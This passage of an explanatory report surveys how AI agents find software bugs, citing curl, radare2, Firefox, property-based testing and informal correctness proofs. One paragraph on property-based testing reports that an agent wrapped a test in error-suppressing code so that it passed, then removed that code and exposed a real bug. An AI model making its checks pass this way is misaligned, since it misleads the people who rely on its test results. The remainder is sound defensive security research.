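The true positive rate is 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities count and 91% if all real bugs do. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". 80% of them turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year. The team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of these reports a few months earlier.

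Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, and Anthropic's reviewers check low-severity findings last. The findings therefore give some idea of what the unreviewed candidates might contain. But they all come from curl, and few projects have been tested as much.

#### radare2

radare2 is a tool for analysing compiled programs. It has over a million lines of code, and one person maintains most of it as a hobby. That maintainer, who writes under the name pancake, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner and two weeks later received 372 reports by email. Each came with a reproducer and AddressSanitizer's output. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, tested every report and saw no false positives.

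pancake checked whether each reported problem was real. The comparable figure for curl is 91%, not the 11% that met curl's standard for a vulnerability. pancake's article does not classify the 372 by severity as curl did, so readers cannot tell how many would have met that standard.

The projects differ too. Companies and researchers have audited curl repeatedly, whereas one person maintains radare2, a much larger program. pancake had also used an AI model to write detailed guidance for the scanner, and thinks the guidance helped Claude reach some obscure parts of the code.

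### When a real crash is not a vulnerability

A sanitizer can detect that a program misused memory, but not whether an attacker would gain anything from the error. Developers use a threat model to judge this. A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might attack the program, what they can control and what the program must protect.

In the `read_name` example from the first section, an excessive length in the file makes the program write past the end of a buffer. If the file arrives by email from a stranger, this is a vulnerability. If it is instead a settings file that only the program's user can edit, and the program runs with no more privileges than that user, the overflow gives an attacker nothing new, because anyone able to plant the bad length could already do whatever the user can. AddressSanitizer would produce the same report in both cases, and the developers should add the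 missing check either way.

Libraries raise a similar problem, because their documentation may make the calling program responsible for avoiding certain mistakes. The three false positives in curl's May scan were of this sort.

curl has a label for bugs that fall below the line. When someone reports a possible vulnerability, the team first marks it "ASSESS" and invites comments. It then chooses "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM", as Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains, while more serious reports stay private. "NONE" means that the risk is absent or too small to count as low, and the team treats the report as "just a bug". Even a low-severity vulnerability must be a security problem, though one that is very hard or unlikely to trigger. The policy published by curl gives unusual timing, rare options and particular platforms as reasons for that rating.

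Mozilla usually rates a Firefox bug as high severity if AddressSanitizer detects a symptom such as the use of memory after its release, without building an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug. Its threat model assumes that any such bug could be exploitable with enough effort. Mozilla says this approach avoids wrongly dismissing dangerous bugs and leaves more time to find and fix others.

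Of the 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the 180 might have received a lower rating under curl's rules. Mozilla's stricter standard suits a browser, which runs programs from any website its user visits. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out of Firefox's sandbox, so a high rating doesn't mean that a bug could take over a computer on its own.

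Mozilla fixed all 271 bugs it counted, so the figure is firmer evidence than a count of candidates. But Mozilla has not said how many of the agents' reports its engineers rejected, so there is no true positive rate to compare with those from curl or Anthropic's reviewers.

### Are rule-based tools worse?

The true positive rates for rule-based static analysis from earlier sections can be set beside Claude's. They are for the warnings before any language model sorted them:

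| Reports reviewed | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 200 static-analysis warnings on Android kernel drivers (Li and colleagues) | 20% |
| 50 CodeQL warnings on Java projects (Xiong and Zhang) | 38% |
| 50 CodeQL warnings on C and C++ code (Xiong and Zhang) | 56% |
| 45 OSS Scanner reports on curl, counting all real bugs | 91% |
| 6,376 Claude findings reviewed for Anthropic | 94% |

The difference is large, and running the code probably explains much of it. But the studies used different programs and different standards. Some of the C and C++ warnings were about things like unused variables, which Xiong and Zhang could count as real without showing any security risk. If reviewers had judged the static warnings as strictly as curl judged vulnerabilities, fewer of them would probably have counted as real. Under curl's standard, OSS Scanner's rate was 11%. A fair comparison would need the same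 people to review both tools' reports on the same code, and no published study appears to have done this.

Stenberg has used both kinds of tool on curl for some time and finds AI analysers "significantly better" than any traditional ones. For example, they can detect code that doesn't match its comments or that breaks the rules of an internet protocol. They can also check code for platforms where the team can't run its other analysers. This is an experienced developer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone who described much of the excitement about Mythos as marketing.

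### The gap between finding and fixing

By 22 May 2026, maintainers had fixed 97 (6%) of the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, they had fixed 629 (12%) of 5,087. Over the same period, the number of reported vulnerabilities without a known fix grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

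In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were still within the 90-day period, it was probably missing unannounced fixes, and it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. By November, the 90-day period had passed for the May reports, but more than two-thirds of all the reports came later.

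Confirmed findings also wait to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest, though some are duplicates that it would have no reason to send.

Maintainers also receive reports from many other people who search with AI. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting about ten vulnerability reports a day and that sorting them had taken most of the week. Two days later, curl began handling all low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone could help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports and describes the main maintainers as overloaded. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions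 to be below high severity. However, handling reports in public lets attackers read about a minor flaw before users have the fix.

True reports can take as much work as false ones. The 41 real problems in curl's batch all needed attention, and 11 were still pending on 18 November. Stenberg complains that the reports were far too long, even for simple bugs, and that no user had ever encountered most of the problems. If the findings remain this trivial, curl may leave the programme.

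The proposed fixes save only some of this work. A few for curl were almost exactly right, but pancake found that the ones for radare2 often dealt with the symptom instead of the cause, or left similar bugs in nearby code. pancake's employer allowed two weeks for the work. With help from several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 of the 372 bugs in four days.

Projects with paid staff can fix bugs much faster. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which fixed 423 security bugs in April. Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer, so fixes now reach users sooner. Companies that fix their own code also save time because they don't have to report bugs to volunteers and wait. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release.

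### How many bugs did the agents miss?

These totals can't be converted into detection rates, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in curl, radare2 or Firefox. Later searches show that the agents missed some. The May scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability, but in October curl published 24 with a single release, six weeks after the previous release (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026). Unless most of those were in code written since May, the scan missed them. The scan may also not have been thorough, since readers of Stenberg's post suspected that someone had run the model only once.

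radare2 had a similar experience. Earlier in 2026, pancake had used OpenAI's security tool Daybreak on the program and fixed everything it reported. OSS Scanner then found 372 more problems. While fixing those, pancake had agents look for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code, and a single report could lead to another four bugs. The list eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

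## Can agents find bugs that do not crash the program?

Agents can find logic bugs, in which a program breaks its intended rules without crashing, but reports of these bugs are harder to check than reports of memory errors. A sanitizer can show whether a program misused memory. Most logic bugs give no such signal, so someone has to establish what the program should have done before judging the result wrong.

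The function below fetches an invoice for a customer who has logged in to a website:

```python
def get_invoice(customer, invoice_number):
    invoice = database.load(invoice_number)
    return invoice
```

If a function returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to the customer requesting it, anyone with an account can read other people's invoices. The program uses memory correctly, returns a valid invoice and logs no error, so a fuzzer could fetch thousands of strangers' invoices without recording a problem. The same code would be correct on a website that publishes a government's invoices for anyone to read.

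In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which belong to a particular program. Memory safety is universal, so one sanitizer works on almost any C program. "Every voter can only vote once" is arbitrary, and so is the rule about who may read an invoice. No general tool can contain all such rules, and developers often don't write them down.

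### What can take the place of a crash?

One substitute is a stated property, something that should be true for every input. For the invoices, the property is that customers receive only their own. A test could create two customers, request invoices at random as one of them, and fail if it receives an invoice that belongs to the other. With that test, an ordinary fuzzer can find the bug.

*How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) describes fuzzing web browsers for logic bugs. A modern browser handles each website in its own restricted process, so that a malicious site can't read another site's cookies. The browser's central process must track which process belongs to which site, and a mistake there can leak data without a crash. Drescher's team modified the browsers slightly to detect breaches of this separation, then ran a fuzzer focused on navigation and messages between sites. The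 fuzzer found four bugs in Chrome and Firefox. Fuzzers can therefore find logic bugs if someone supplies the oracle, but these oracles cover only one of a browser's many rules.

Comparing two implementations also works, because if they should give the same answer and don't, at least one is wrong. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from `regex`, a Rust library that searches text for patterns. When an older version searched the text "zabb" for either "any character followed by abb" or just "b", it returned only the "b". It should have returned the whole text, which also matches and starts earlier. Another programmer's fuzzer had missed this bug because it had no correct answers to compare with. matklad wrote a small new fuzzer, which found a different bug in that version and then this one. matklad knew what to look for and so calls the argument "very weak", but the extra bug is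 some evidence that the method works.

Compilers suit comparison too, because a compiled program should behave as its source code describes. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports on a search for cases where it does not, and its subtitle mentions spending $10,000 in an afternoon. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and a new mode for Claude Code, Lebar estimated from early experiments that each medium- or high-severity bug cost perhaps a fifth as much to find as before, with very large error bars. However, few websites have a second implementation of their permission rules, and comparing two implementations would miss a bug if the developers of both had misunderstood a rule in the same way.

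A written specification can cover more of a program's behaviour. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of a company that sells verification, discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 restate the code of a software kit in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and got 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but stress that a checked proof covers only the specification and the model of the program it uses. Suppose an AI specifies `get_invoice` as "returns the invoice with the requested number". A computer could confirm a proof that the function meets this specification even if the function lets customers read each other's invoices.

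If there is no property, second implementation or specification to check against, the agent must judge for itself what the code is meant to do. Language models have learned from a lot of similar code, so an agent would probably guess that invoices are private. It can look for evidence for that guess elsewhere in the project. If the functions that fetch orders and payments both check who owns them, the missing check in `get_invoice` looks like an oversight.

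An agent can write a test for a bug it suspects, but a failing test is weaker evidence than a sanitizer report. No input will trigger a memory error that the agent only imagined. But if the agent imagines a rule that the program was never meant to follow, it can easily write a test that fails every time, because the agent chose the expected result. Someone still has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

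### Letting an agent infer the properties

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an agent's guesses are correct. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and Hypothesis, a tool that generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated property. It read a Python module and its documentation, proposed properties, and wrote and ran tests for them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test or the program was wrong, then revised the test or wrote a bug report.

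A tester can check many useful properties without knowing the right answer in advance. For instance, encoding data and then decoding it should return the original data, and a fast version of a function should give the same results as a simple one. Maaz and colleagues told the agent to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code used it.

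A property can also be too weak. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues illustrate the method with a sorting function and a test that each item in the result is at least as large as the one before. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test. The agent sometimes noticed that its own tests checked nothing. One test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. When the agent removed that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

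The agent ran on 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports. Claude then scored the reports, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 28 of the 50 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid bugs in the top-scoring 80% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

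The search cost $5.56 per report, and the researchers estimate that it cost $9.93 per valid bug. That estimate assumes that 56% of all the reports were valid, but the 56% comes from a sample that left out the lowest-scoring fifth of reports to avoid clear false alarms. If none of that fifth were valid, the overall rate would be 45% and each valid bug would have cost about $12.40.

Two researchers judged each report separately and often disagreed about what counted as a bug. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The 56% therefore depends partly on how they settled their disagreements.

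With stricter ranking, a developer who read only the top reports would see few false alarms but miss nearly all of the bugs. Of the 21 reports that received full marks on an improved scoring scheme, 18 (86%) were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. But if 45% to 56% of all 984 reports were valid, those 18 were only about 3–4% of the valid ones.

The researchers sent five of the more interesting findings to developers. In NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services, a function meant to split a collection into pieces kept returning the first piece. Developers accepted fixes for these two bugs and for a missing bracket in a third package, and the researchers submitted a fix for a fourth finding.

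The fifth finding was a false alarm. The agent had assumed that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The failure was repeatable, and the agent's assumption was reasonable but wrong. Another report was about an object in the `requests` package that did not behave like a Python dictionary, although its name and design made it look like one. The maintainer had explained three years earlier that it was never meant to behave like one.

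Later, the researchers ran the agent with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten important packages and paid three experts to review the most serious findings. The reviews took an average of an hour per bug, and the researchers dropped any bug that even one expert was unsure about. This gives some idea of how much work it takes to check bugs by human judgement instead of with a sanitizer.

The study covered bugs of every kind, so its percentages aren't true positive rates for vulnerabilities alone. They are well below the 91% of OSS Scanner's reports that the curl project accepted as real bugs. A year's improvement in models may explain the gap as much as the type of bug does.

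### Anthropic's comparison of four methods

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both historical and new. It found that the simplest methods worked best. The two best were agentic code review and informal correctness proofs, according to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026).

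In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the program always does what it should, and treats any step it cannot justify as a possible bug. For `get_invoice`, the model would try to show that the invoice always belongs to the customer, but would find no line that guarantees this.

These proofs are informal, meaning that no computer checks the reasoning, so a model can make a mistake and miss a real bug. That would be a serious weakness when certifying a program, but it matters less when searching for bugs, because a failed proof points to a specific case that someone can test.

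The researchers applied this to Rust, whose compiler is supposed to reject any program that could access invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. They asked Claude to prove that the compiler always does so. Claude instead produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, because of a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. The researchers also found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

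The logic bug is that the Rust compiler accepts the five-line program, which it should reject. The compiler does not crash, but the accepted program makes a memory error when it runs, which a sanitizer can detect. Rust's promise is also public and precise, so nobody needs to guess what the compiler should have done. The result is strong evidence that a model can find serious logic bugs when the rule is this clear, but weaker evidence that it can find them in a shop or hospital system, where only the people who built it may know the rules.

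The success of simple methods fits some of the earlier results on memory-safety bugs, although Revelio's elaborate scaffold did better than general coding agents.

### Protections that switch off silently

Agents can also look for code that is needlessly exposed to attackers, a problem that does not crash the program. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Rohlf (2026) used Claude to map which code an attacker can reach, so that developers can remove or restrict whatever a given installation doesn't need. Rohlf argues that developers learn nothing about the remaining vulnerabilities by fixing one, whereas making code harder to reach reduces the harm from vulnerabilities nobody has found.

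*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude worked through more than five million lines of code in 25 open-source projects and listed over 17,000 settings, 3,842 of which affected a security control. Rohlf sorted the projects by whether access should be open to the public, limited to people who log in, or restricted to the operator. Claude could then compare the code with this rough statement of intent.

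The search produced 493 issues. *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three types: code that is reachable by default but serves no purpose there, settings that weaken protections when combined, and complex code that runs before a security check. Claude found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of them switched off a protection.

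One of these conflicts had existed for 21 years. One setting required everyone who connected to a server to prove their identity with a certificate, but another setting, meant only to delay that check, cancelled it, so the server accepted anyone. In four unrelated projects, a rule that blocked a computer by name stopped working if the administrator had turned off name lookup. The server compared the blocked name with the computer's numerical address, found that they didn't match, and let the computer in.

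These cases are among the easier logic bugs to confirm because the settings define the correct behavior. A server set to require certificates should reject clients that lack them, and anyone can test this by starting the server with both settings and trying to connect without a certificate. Big Sleep's reports about V8's safety settings were similar.

The other issues depend more on judgment. All 11 projects that require a login had code that people could reach before logging in, and Anthropic says these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own. A test can prove that the code is reachable, but only someone who knows what the software is for can decide that it shouldn't be. Therefore, not all 493 issues are vulnerabilities. Disabled protections account for 94 of them, or about a fifth.

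This kind of finding can still lead to a change. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, Claude noticed that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental cryptographic method even when an administrator had excluded that method. OpenSSH processed a key before checking whether keys of that type were allowed. Its developers moved the check earlier in version 10.5, and Claude then found two gaps in the fix.

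### What a fixed rule can catch

Rule-based checks can find bugs without a crash. A rule can find every place where a program turns off certificate checking or calls a function that the team has banned. Rules can even be more dependable than an agent for such bugs. The agent in Xiong and Zhang's tests usually dismissed weak hashing, whereas a rule with a list of weak methods checks for them every time.

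Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, and VentureBeat both overstate the difference between the company's scanner and traditional ones. *Claude Security* says traditional scanners match code "against patterns someone has already written rules for", and VentureBeat adds that Anthropic's tool catches flaws in business logic and access control "that no rule set covers". The product page also presents tracing data across files as something that sets Claude apart, but CodeQL and Semgrep can do that too. A team can also write its own rule that any function that loads an invoice must call `check_owner`, and that rule would flag `get_invoice`.

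The rule would not show whether `check_owner` compares the right customer numbers, and somebody would have to think of the rule first. Rules for conflicts between settings are hard to think of in advance. The 25 projects had an average of about 154 settings each that affected security. That many settings can form almost 12,000 pairs, and nobody writes a rule for each pair. Once an agent has found a pair that conflicts, a developer can add a rule for it.

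The table shows what each tool can establish about bugs that don't crash:

| Problem | Fuzzer | Rule check | Agent that runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned call or unsafe setting in the code | Usually misses it | Confirms that it is there, if a rule exists | Can find it and suggest whether it matters |
| Two settings that cancel a protection | Needs a test for that protection | Needs a rule for that pair | Can confirm it by running the program with both |
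| Wrong answer from a function | Confirms it, given a property or a second implementation | Usually misses it | Can write the property and confirm that the program breaks it |
| Missing permission check | Needs a test that knows who has access | Can flag a missing call that the team requires | Can confirm it if the project states who has access |
| Code that is reachable without good reason | Can show that it is reachable | Needs a rule for that project | Can show that it is reachable and suggest that it shouldn't be |

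False reports are hardest to rule out when the agent has inferred what the program should do from a name or from how similar programs behave. Running the test again doesn't help, because a test based on a wrong inference will fail every time. Asking a second model may not help either, if both models make the same natural but wrong assumption.

Maintainers usually know whether a behavior is a bug, but they also have the least time. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) argues that testers always come to a program as outsiders and understand it less well than its maintainers do. Keles had filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, after personally sorting as many as possible, and still wondered whether bugs that billions of users had never encountered mattered.
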